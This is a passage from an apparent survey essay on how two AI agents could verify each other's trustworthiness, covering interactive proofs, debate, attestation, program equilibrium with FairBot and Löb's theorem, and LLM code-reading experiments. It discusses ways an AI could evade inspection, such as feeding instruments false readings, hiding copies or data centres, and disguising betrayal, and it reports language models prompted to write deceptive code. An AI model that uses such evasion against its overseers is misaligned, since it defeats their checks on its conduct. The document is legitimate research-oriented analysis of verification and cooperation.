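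Most related work also deals with single computations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) instead covers statistical claims about a whole model. B might use such a proof to show that it keeps the deal in 99% of situations from an agreed distribution, but it could still break the deal in response to a rare trigger.

Researchers have tried to train verifiers for cases where nobody can write one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) treats the prover and verifier as two networks that learn by playing against each other. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also studies learned verifiers, and suggests that a promising next step is a verifier that can see inside the prover, as A can.

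A learned verifier loses the guarantee that made interactive proofs attractive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which a language model doesn't do. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model working near the limit of its ability may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones, losing both completeness and soundness. The paper therefore tests only whether a model's verdicts tend to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. A more capable A would have a higher limit, but a more capable B could also offer arguments beyond it.

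### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested using a second AI to find the flaws. Two AIs debate a question in front of a weaker judge. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one of them to dispute, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to settle. With ideal debaters, debate can also settle any question in PSPACE, and it still works when the judge is an oracle. In experiments with language models as debaters and judges, debate has sometimes made the verdicts more accurate.

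The judge has to assume that the debaters are equally able and that one of them has a reason to tell the truth. In the negotiation, A could copy B and reward the copy for exposing the original. The copy would be exactly as able as B, but it might prefer to help B cheat.

Even a willing opponent can lose to an obfuscated argument, which is an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false, but to win it has to say which one, which requires factoring the number. If it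 guesses right, the debater divides that range into ten again.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick one of these claims and state whether the estimate is too high or too low. It earns a reward in proportion to the estimate's error if it is right and receives a penalty if it is wrong. The two agents repeat this with the chosen claim, and in the last round human judgement replaces the estimate.

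With the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates already imply that the number isn't prime. The prover can't find the factor either, so it can only pick a range at random, and the estimate for that range is probably off by only 0.1. In the next round the error is likely to be about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

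Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that wins on average without using vastly more computation. The estimator may run the prover many times, which A can do because it has a copy of B. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 128 for two claims but more than ten billion for ten, so each round can have only a few claims.

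An honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4, because flaws in a few studies wouldn't change the majority. The estimator can defeat a correct argument if it has no stable version.

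The claim "I never cheat" is naturally unstable. Suppose that in each round B splits its situations in half and claims that both halves are safe. A mistake about either half makes the conclusion false, so ρ is 2. With 300 yes-or-no facts this takes 300 rounds, and the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/2³⁰¹. B would do better with several independent reasons for its honesty, any one of which would be enough. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could still lie about a few. The paper is purely theoretical, and an earlier version had an error in its main theorem, since corrected, that came from the definition of stability.

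### Agents built to be read

B could also make proofs easier by changing how it works. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were much smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow some of them completely. But these models needed far more computing power to reach the same ability.

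Training a model to make its reasoning readable can also reduce its accuracy. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The solutions became easier for people to check too, but the models were less accurate than ones trained only to get the right answer.

A modular agent might lose less. B could leave most of the work to an ordinary network and put the decision to keep the deal in a component small enough for a verifier to handle. The small component would have to detect any betrayal in the large network's plan. If the large network can disguise a betrayal as routine business, a proof that the small one always rejects undisguised betrayals doesn't help A much. For this to work, the plan has to be in a form that leaves little room for disguise, such as a list of shipments with dates and quantities.

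How much ability B should give up depends on what it gets in return. Cooperation is worth 2 to B in the game, so B gains from becoming readable if it loses less than 2 by doing so. It also needn't stay readable for long, since it could use a simple, verifiable program to carry out the deal and then return to its usual form.

All this assumes that superintelligences will be opaque neural networks, which the reply to Marcellino called into question. An AI written deliberately, part by part, could come with a proof for each part. Superintelligences may be built this way, but nobody has built an AI of this kind as capable as today's networks. AIs that design other AIs might also care more about speed than readability, unless being trusted is valuable enough to outweigh the lost speed.

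### Is this the program that is running?

A flawless proof about a program is useless if B shows A that program but runs a different one. A mathematical proof alone can't establish which program is running on B's computers, because that is a fact about the physical world.

A could connect its own instruments to B's processors, copy their memory and work out what program they are running. But B may have installed equipment that feeds the instruments false readings, or may replace the program as soon as A removes them. A large AI also runs on many thousands of chips, possibly in several countries. B could move a smaller version of itself onto one machine for A to inspect, but A would need to know how the smaller version relates to the full one, and whether B has kept other copies.

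Trusted hardware is meant to make inspection unnecessary. Some processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When a program starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint together with a random number that A has just sent, so that B can't reuse an old signature. This protects A only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody can extract the key. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors. A superintelligence with the processor in its own building would be a much more dangerous attacker, and it might even have manufactured the processor.

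Cryptography can provide part of such a proof without relying on trusted hardware. *Sable* (2026) describes a system in which the owner of a language model publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. The owner can then prove that a particular output came from those weights. Under standard idealised assumptions about the fingerprinting function, a cheater who evaluates the function 2⁸⁰ times, or about 10²⁴, has at most about a one in 11 million chance of passing off a false output. About 19,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. That limit doesn't matter here, since A can already see B's weights.

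Such a proof shows that a particular program produced an output, but not that the information given to the program was true. If B can insert a false message saying that A has already broken the deal, an honest program may break the deal because it believes the message. The *Sable* paper acknowledges that the proof covers text added after the user's request, such as search results, only if the user can check where it came from.

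The proof also doesn't show that B is running nothing else. A could try to prevent this by using up B's spare computing power. Suppose B can do 100 units of work per second and the agreed program needs 60. A could demand that B use the other 40 to solve puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. This works only if A knows B's true capacity. If B has found a way to run the agreed program with 50 units, or has hidden a data centre, it can still run other programs. B may also refuse, because it would have no computing power left to defend itself.

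A can avoid some of these difficulties by making the deal depend on proofs. If A accepts a shipment order only when B proves that the agreed program issued it, B's other programs can't forge one, though they can still harm A in ways that don't involve orders.

### What will run tomorrow

B may also change after signing the deal, unless both agents have agreed not to modify themselves until the deal is over. A less restrictive remedy, adapted from proof-carrying code, is to have a small, fixed checker that installs a new version of B only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the same policy and leaves the checker in place. Then, if the first version keeps the deal, every later version will too.

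Gödel's theorem would be an obstacle if B had to prove in advance that every proof its future versions accept will be correct, because B would in effect be proving its own rules consistent. The checker avoids this by examining each proof when it arrives, and A only has to decide whether to trust the rules. The physical problem is harder to avoid, because whoever controls the hardware can overwrite the checker. B can also build another agent that never agreed to anything, without changing its own code.

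For these reasons, some people think A and B should build a new agent together instead of inspecting each other. They would build it on neutral ground where both can watch every step, give it a compromise between their goals, and hand over the resources covered by the deal. Neither would have to interpret a mind that the other had built in private. They could choose a readable design and require a proof for each part.

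But A and B would have to agree on that design, and each would have to make sure the other hadn't planted a trapdoor in it. If the deal covers two distant places, they would also need two copies of the new agent that stay faithful to the same compromise. Each could still withhold some of its resources or secretly build an agent of its own, which would recreate the original Prisoner's Dilemma. They could reduce this risk by handing over their resources gradually, so that neither ever has much more at stake than the other. Once the new agent is stronger than either of them, it could enforce the rest of the deal, provided it can find whatever they have hidden.

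## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's code?

A can cooperate with B without understanding it, because A only needs to know whether B will keep their deal. Since this is one choice in one situation, A should be able to find out by running B once, unless each agent's choice depends on the other's. In that case, running each other leads to the endless nesting of simulations described at the start. Since the 1980s, researchers have found several ways to write programs whose choices depend on each other without endless nesting.

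### Programs that recognise their own copies

In a program game, the players don't choose between cooperating and defecting. Each submits a program, the programs receive each other's text, and their outputs count as the players' moves. A and B could settle their deal this way by each writing a short program to decide for them. A program equilibrium is a set of programs that read one another, none of whose owners gains by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, along with a very simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which others had already described in the 1980s:

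1. Compare the other program's text with your own.
2. If they are identical, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

If A submits this program, B can submit the same one and get 2. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 0. The same is true for A, so neither gains by switching. Both cooperate in a game where ordinary players would both defect.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could still get if the other tried to give it as little as possible. In the deal between A and B, that minimum is 0. So in another equilibrium, A always cooperates and B cooperates 80% of the time, which gives A an average of 1.4 and B an average of 2.2. A and B would still have to agree on which equilibrium to use.

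The program only compares characters, which takes almost no time and requires no interpretation, so Rice's theorem has no bearing on it. But because it requires an exact match, it fails to cooperate with nearly every partner worth cooperating with. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores) to one of two copies is enough to make them defect against each other. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview by Filan, Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AIs, gives the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing, but because their text differs, they defect and both players get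 0.

A and B can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand. That is harder for agents that write their programs at different times without talking to each other. A program could also contain a list of acceptable partners, but somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which responds to what the other program does rather than to the exact wording of its code. FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard set of rules for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the rules prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

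Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can make the first move. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got this wrong at first. Most expected the search for a proof to become circular and fail, so that both programs would defect.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It states that a set of rules that can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X itself. This is surprising, because one might expect a trustworthy set of rules to prove that sentence for every X, including false ones. Gödel's result about consistency is the special case where X is "1 = 2". The sentence then amounts to a claim that the rules never prove 1 = 2, and any rules that could prove this claim could also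 prove 1 = 2.

Here is how the theorem applies to two FairBots, which may be written differently:

1. From the code of the second program, one can prove that if there is a proof that the first cooperates, then the second cooperates.
2. From the code of the first program, one can prove the same thing with the two programs swapped.
3. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof about each of them. So one can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
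4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that both cooperate.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

Step 4 is the main step, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows how it avoids an infinite regress. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose S has a proof. Then it can also be proved from the rules that S has a proof, since this only takes checking the proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. This shows that if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate. But that statement is S, so we have proved S. Therefore S does have a proof, and both programs cooperate.

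Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists, which rules out mutual defection. If there were no proof, both programs would fail to find one and defect, and that outcome would be just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides the argument into two parts: the programs cooperate with each other, and neither player could do better with another program. In the deal, if B replaces FairBot with a program that defects, B gets 0 instead of 2, because A's FairBot can't prove the falsehood that B will cooperate, so it defects too. B can't gain by waiting until A has finished its proof and then defecting, because a program with that plan is different from FairBot from the start, and A would have been reading that program.

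Two FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, and they can use somewhat different rules of proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule FairBot out, because FairBot is sound but not complete, meaning that it never wrongly proves that another program will cooperate but can fail to recognize some programs that would.

Barasz and colleagues consider it a defect that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, since defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. It needs slightly stronger rules for the second proof. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that the program will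 cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that FairBot's rules are consistent, which those rules can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as described so far, can search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch's version stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case, which implies that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. Roughly, this works because the proof of their cooperation has a fixed part and a part that mentions k. Writing down a large number takes very few characters compared with its size (a googol, 10¹⁰⁰, has only 101 digits), so as k grows, it soon exceeds the length of the proof.

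The result extends to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will. The programs can have different authors and different limits on proof length, provided each searches for longer proofs when the other program is longer.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare several programs of this kind. When they asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two bounded FairBots would do, about 95% guessed wrong after five minutes of discussion. The results for other rules are no easier to guess. With a large enough limit on proof length, each of these programs does the following when it meets a copy of itself:

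| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooperate only with a proof that the other will cooperate (FairBot) | Both cooperate |
| Cooperate unless there is a proof that the other will defect | Both defect |
| Cooperate only with a proof that "if I cooperate, so will the other" | Both cooperate |
| Defect only with a proof that "if I cooperate, the other will defect" | Both defect |

Two copies of the second program defect against each other, even though it seems kinder than the first and never defects against a program that cooperates. Each copy would defect if it found a proof that the other will, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both defect, and they find it. Two copies of the third program cooperate, although they resemble two people in a stand-off who each say "I will if you will".

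A takes a risk if it follows the natural policy of cooperating unless it catches B planning to cheat. If B follows the same policy and both are good at finding proofs, they may end up cheating each other for that reason alone. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to open themselves to inspection should first switch from giving each other the benefit of the doubt to requiring positive evidence. They admit that the theory is still young. For example, they couldn't prove what happens when the first program in the table meets the second, although they conjecture that the first defects and the second cooperates.

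Searching for proofs in alphabetical order is far too slow to be practical. If the rules use 100 different characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters to check. But the theorems don't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs first check the known proof that they cooperate, each finishes in a fraction of a second. The proof is in effect a certificate that B could send to A.

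A program like FairBot also rewards partners for being easy to read. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot won't cooperate with an opponent whose code is tangled, even if the opponent would cooperate, because FairBot won't find a proof of this. If many agents used such programs, the others would have a reason to make themselves readable.

### Simulation with a way out

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, does without proofs. His program chooses a small probability ε and does the following:

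1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy what it does.

If A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.1, A's program has a 90% chance of starting a simulation of B's. The simulated program has a 90% chance of starting a simulation of A's, and so on. The chance that the chain contains at least n simulations is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its expected length is

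0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 simulations.

B's program also starts a chain, and the two chains together contain 18 runs on average. The last program in each chain cooperates without running the other, the program that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, although each has only a one-in-ten chance of cooperating without first running the other.

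B has no reason to submit something else. If B's program cooperates with probability q, A's program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. In this game, A's cooperation adds 3 to B's payoff and B's own cooperation subtracts 1, so B's average payoff is 3 × (0.1 + 0.9q) − q = 0.3 + 1.7q. This is highest at q = 1, where B gets 2, compared with 0.3 for a program that always defects.

Because of the leap of faith, A loses an average of 0.1 to a program that always defects. Setting ε to 0.01 cuts this loss to 0.01, but raises the expected length of each chain from 9 simulations to 99. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, also counts long running times as a weakness of this approach. Even with ε = 0.1, nearly one chain in a hundred contains 44 simulations or more, which could be a problem if A has a deadline.

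Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In his program, the earlier rounds take place inside the simulations. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a FairBot that searches for proofs instead of running simulations.

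The method breaks down with three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that a program that simulates each of the other two with probability 0.9 starts 1.8 simulations on average. Each of these starts another 1.8, so the tenth level contains about 357 on average and the process may never end. The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Each program removes the beginning of the list before running the others, so every simulation is closer to the stopping point than the program that started it. This method can achieve essentially all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, and the paper proves that no simulation-based method can do so without shared random numbers.

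### Tournaments between people's programs

In 2013, LessWrong users held a tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code and played the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse opponents failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored their opponent's code and played randomly. A second tournament in 2014 provided a safe built-in way to simulate the opponent, so entrants didn't have to handle endlessly nested simulations themselves.

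Oesterheld recalls in the interview with Filan that many programs in an early tournament of this kind just checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway. Filan took part in a later tournament on the forecasting site Manifold, where each entrant could submit up to three short JavaScript programs. Programs that ran too long were disqualified. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan thinks simple checks like this were better than nothing for people who couldn't write anything cleverer. But he realised afterwards that he should have entered one serious program and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else, and bet on the serious one in the tournament's prediction market.

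The tournaments show how easily a reader can misjudge a program by relying on what its code looks like, since anyone can copy in a friendly-looking line that the program never runs. But the tournaments are weak evidence about A and B, because amateurs with little time wrote short programs, and most of the theory above was new or didn't exist yet. The entrants also couldn't agree on a program beforehand, which two agents negotiating a deal could do.

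### Language models as readers and authors

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code. They gave each model 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. When the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still answered correctly for 84.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on friendly-sounding names. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

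These models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The task was also easy in one respect, because the right answers came from running each program for ten rounds, which an interpreter could have done too. And replacing names isn't obfuscation in the cryptographic sense, because it leaves the program's steps visible.

In a second experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, an openly available language model, each wrote a Python program that could read its opponent's code, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. After each game, the copies saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing.

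The deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents. They tried to exploit their opponents most often and were nearly the only ones to write misleading code, but the cooperative models often wrote defences against it. In a simulation where the more successful of the three types became more common, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative models and one with only deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the models that simply maximised their score took over.

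The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of the ten attempts, and much less after that. By then the models had seen how their opponents behaved, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether reading code can create cooperation, because tit for tat can sustain cooperation between players who can't read each other's code. Tit for tat depends on a history of past behavior, which A doesn't have if B needs to cheat only once.

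### Strategies written in plain language

Glass's own experiment avoids the complication of repeated rounds. In his open-strategy dictator game, each player's strategy is a short document in English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, and this decision can depend on the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played the dictator against every strategy, including itself, for 81 decisions.

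Glass assumes that extra units are worth less to a player that already has many, so that v units have a value of ln(1 + v). Sharing then costs the dictator about 0.68 and gives the other player about 3.43, five times as much. These were the total scores, from both roles:

| Strategy, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| Mirror: share if the other would share with you | 59.06 |
| Coalition: share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone or support takers | 59.01 |
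| Chivalry: treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Share with those who follow norms of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| Share with those who seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Share with those whose copies would cooperate with one another | 55.62 |
| Share with those whose decisions depend on the other player | 52.86 |
| Always share | 48.08 |
| Always take | 40.43 |

Strategies that shared with some players but not others did best, as program equilibrium theory would suggest. Glass had two other models make the same 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 97.5% of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus 4.6 on 96.3%. All the disagreements were over borderline cases.

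Two of the results are less reassuring for A. When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule "share if the other would share with you" is consistent with both mutual sharing and mutual taking. FairBot resolves this ambiguity through Löb's theorem, but here the language model acting as judge simply chose mutual sharing. Glass accepts that this outcome comes from the judge and not the strategy. In the second result, Coalition and Chivalry take from each other, although both reward cooperation and punish cheating. Coalition punishes players who share with everyone, and Chivalry punishes anyone who punishes them. A and B could therefore read each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third agent.

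The game also assumes away the hardest part of A's problem. The judge makes each player do what its document says, so the document always describes the player's behaviour correctly. Outside the game, B could give A a strategy that has nothing to do with what B's network will do. The ranking also depends on which strategies take part. Glass notes that no strategy can be best against all possible opponents, since someone can always write one that recognises it and treats it badly.

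### From short programs to billions of weights

Recognising copies is as easy for a large network as for a short program, since an ordinary computer could compare two files of seven billion weights in seconds. Many copies of one AI model normally run at once, so copies might often meet. But a copy's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its weights, and copies that work for different owners have different instructions. A program that compares the instructions too will therefore reject nearly every partner. If it compares only the weights, someone must first establish that no instructions would make the other copy cheat, which is the original problem again. When different developers trained A and B, exact comparison is useless unless both agents hand the decision to a shared program.

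Proofs are the least promising approach. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output, and current verifiers can handle only small ones. Critch's theorem about programs with different authors doesn't remove this obstacle. It requires a limit on the length of proofs searched that grows faster than the length of the other program. For a network with seven billion weights, that limit would be many billions of characters. The theorem also requires that each program provably cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. FairBot has this property because someone wrote it into a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to prove it for a network whose behaviour comes from training.

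Simulation carries over best, because running a network doesn't require understanding it. But the chain of nine simulations would mean running nine large AIs, each of which might take hours to decide. Each simulation also has to be a good enough copy of reality. In a program game this is automatic, because a program's only inputs are the other program's text and some random numbers, which look the same in a simulation. A real B has memories and a view of the outside world, and if A gets any of these wrong, B may notice that it is being simulated.

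A and B could avoid much of this problem by leaving their networks out of the decision. Each would write a short FairBot and give it sole control over whether to sign, so each would need to read only a page of the other's code. This would let two agents that can't interpret each other make their choices depend on each other's. But the FairBots can prove only what the FairBots will output. If "cooperate" means transferring a payment that the short program controls, the proof covers the whole agreement. If it means a year of honest conduct by B's network, the network can still cheat after B's FairBot outputs "cooperate" as proved.

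## How accurate must the reading be before trust is warranted?

When a deal depends on how B's network behaves, A has to read the network and will sometimes misread it. How often A can tolerate being wrong depends mainly on how much A would lose if B betrayed it.

Suppose agent A inspects agent B and then either trusts it or refuses to deal. If A refuses, both get 0. If A trusts B and B honours the deal, each gains 2. If A trusts B and B cheats, A loses 1 and B gains 3. An honest B passes A's inspection with probability 0.9, and a cheating B passes with probability c.

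An honest B expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a cheating B expects 3c, so B does better by being honest only if c is below 0.6. A could miss more than half of all cheats and honesty would still be better for B, because cheating adds only 1 to B's payoff and a refusal reduces it by 2.

Whether A should trust a subject that passes is a separate question, and the answer depends on how common honest subjects are. If half are honest, A expects to gain 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 from them and to lose 0.5 × c to the cheats, so dealing pays however bad the inspection is. But if a betrayal costs A 1,000 instead of 1, the expected loss is 500c, and trust pays only if c is below 0.0018. A then has to catch all but about one cheat in 556. Other mixtures of subjects give these limits on c:

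| Share of subjects that are honest | Limit if betrayal costs 1 | Limit if betrayal costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 0.18 |
| 50% | none | 0.0018 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.000018 |

The best tool in the AuditBench tests found the planted behaviour in 58% of attempts, so it would have missed about 42% of cheats. That detection rate is high enough to make honesty the better choice in this example, but far too low to warrant trust if a betrayal means a loss of 1,000 and half the subjects cheat.

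To show with 95% confidence that its interpreter meets the stricter standard, with c below 0.0018, A would have to test it on about 1,700 known cheats and catch every one. Those cheats would also have to be as hard to detect as the real ones, which A can't ensure if B is cleverer than whoever made them.

### Dispositions that show

Philosophers and economists have worked on a version of this problem for people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier asked why self-interested people should keep an agreement when they would gain more by breaking it. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) illustrates the problem with Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. Armed and suspicious people would all be better off if everyone gave up the right to use force, but each does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to enforce the peace, while Gauthier looked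 for a solution without one by asking what type of agent it is best to be.

A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if keeping it serves its interests best. A constrained maximiser is willing to keep agreements for their own sake, but only if it expects to do better by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated. So it has to estimate how likely the others are to cooperate. Gauthier thought of people as translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly.

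The payoffs of the deal between A and B show how good the reading has to be. Let r be the share of agents that are constrained maximisers. Suppose two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. Suppose also that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind, and falls victim to it, with probability q. The average payoffs are:

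- constrained maximiser: 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximiser: 3rq

So constraint is the better strategy if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r). The fewer agents are constrained, the more accurately a constrained agent has to read others. When nearly everyone is constrained, p has to be only 1.5 times q, the same ratio as 0.9 to 0.6 in the opening example. When half are constrained, p has to be twice q, and when one in a hundred is, 51 times q.

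*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation and working out what values such probabilities can take, but argues that the model still fails to show that constraint is a rational choice. Gauthier's argument arguably works only for one person joining a population of people who follow fixed rules. This objection is serious because the formula above treats r as given. If all the agents choose their dispositions at once, r depends on what they choose. A population of cheats is then stable, since the first agent to become honest would only lose by it. A population of honest agents is also stable if its members read each other well enough, but accurate reading alone doesn't move a population from cheating to honesty.

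Having a disposition also doesn't guarantee acting on it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of how others will treat you, and that once you have it, it is rational to act on it. Yet B could gain 1 by dropping its honest disposition as soon as A has finished reading. A needs to check whether B has any plan or means to do this, but doesn't need to settle whether it would be rational.

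The economist Robert Frank notes in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that a blush can give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but that people who are known to blush have a great advantage where trust matters. In his model, tastes emerge according to how well they help people commit to actions that will look unattractive later, and these tastes are very different from those in standard economic models. A readable network could likewise give away B's lies and so make B easier to trust.

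Others can fake the signal, however. In *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, Frank asks how honest people survived competition with people who only pretended to be honest. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that evolution can't solve the problem by giving people physical characteristics that signal how they will behave. This is plausible because any mark that earns trust benefits a cheat even more than an honest person. B's weights are harder to fake than a blush because they produce its behaviour, whereas a blush only accompanies it. But that advantage disappears if B can obfuscate its weights.

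The same paper claims that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. It proposes a model of partial transparency that avoids the inconsistency and still produces conditional cooperation. The claim is right about agents that both insist on responding to the other's finished decision, but it is too strong for programs such as FairBot, which read each other completely and cooperate without contradiction.

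Reading a subject's reasoning also takes resources. Suppose each reading lowers A's payoff by 0.02, cheats pass 10% of the time, and a betrayal lowers A's payoff by 1. If more than about 98% of subjects are honest, A does better by trusting everyone without reading them. But once A stops reading, cheats get 3 and honest subjects get 2, so cheating spreads until reading is worthwhile again. If subjects can read A's code, A can avoid this cycle by writing the code so that they can see the reading can't be skipped.

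B's incentive to be honest depends on how well it thinks A can read it. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use this idea to explain why people in experiments cooperate even when it costs them money. Their players are "translucent": each believes that a decision to defect may be visible to the other player, who might sense the guilt. Given the deal's payoffs, B will cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that A would notice a switch to cheating and refuse. People may well overestimate how visible their guilt is, but B is less likely to, since it can run A's interpreter on altered copies of itself and count how often they pass.

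### Cooperation under partial transparency

Most of the theory about programs that read each other assumes that each sees all of the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies partial transparency, in which an agent learns something about the other's program but not everything. For instance, agent A might be able to question agent B without seeing its weights, or know only which company trained it.

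In their model, each player submits a program from a known list. Each program receives a belief about the opponent's program instead of its text. The belief assigns a probability to each program on the list, and a transparency map determines which belief the program receives for each possible opponent. With full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted. With no transparency, the belief is the same whichever program the opponent submitted.

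A program that normally reads its opponent's code needs another way to decide when it has only a belief about which program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues have it consider each program the belief allows, work out whether it would cooperate with that program, and add up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call its caution. Under this rule, FairBot is no longer safe from exploitation, because it can cooperate after proving that nine of the ten likeliest opponents would cooperate, and then turn out to be facing the tenth, which defects.

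The right level of caution depends on the stakes. In the opening example, if A loses L when betrayed, A does better on average by trusting when the probability of honesty is above L/(L + 2). This threshold is one third for a loss of 1, 0.8 for a loss of 8, and 0.998 for a loss of 1,000.

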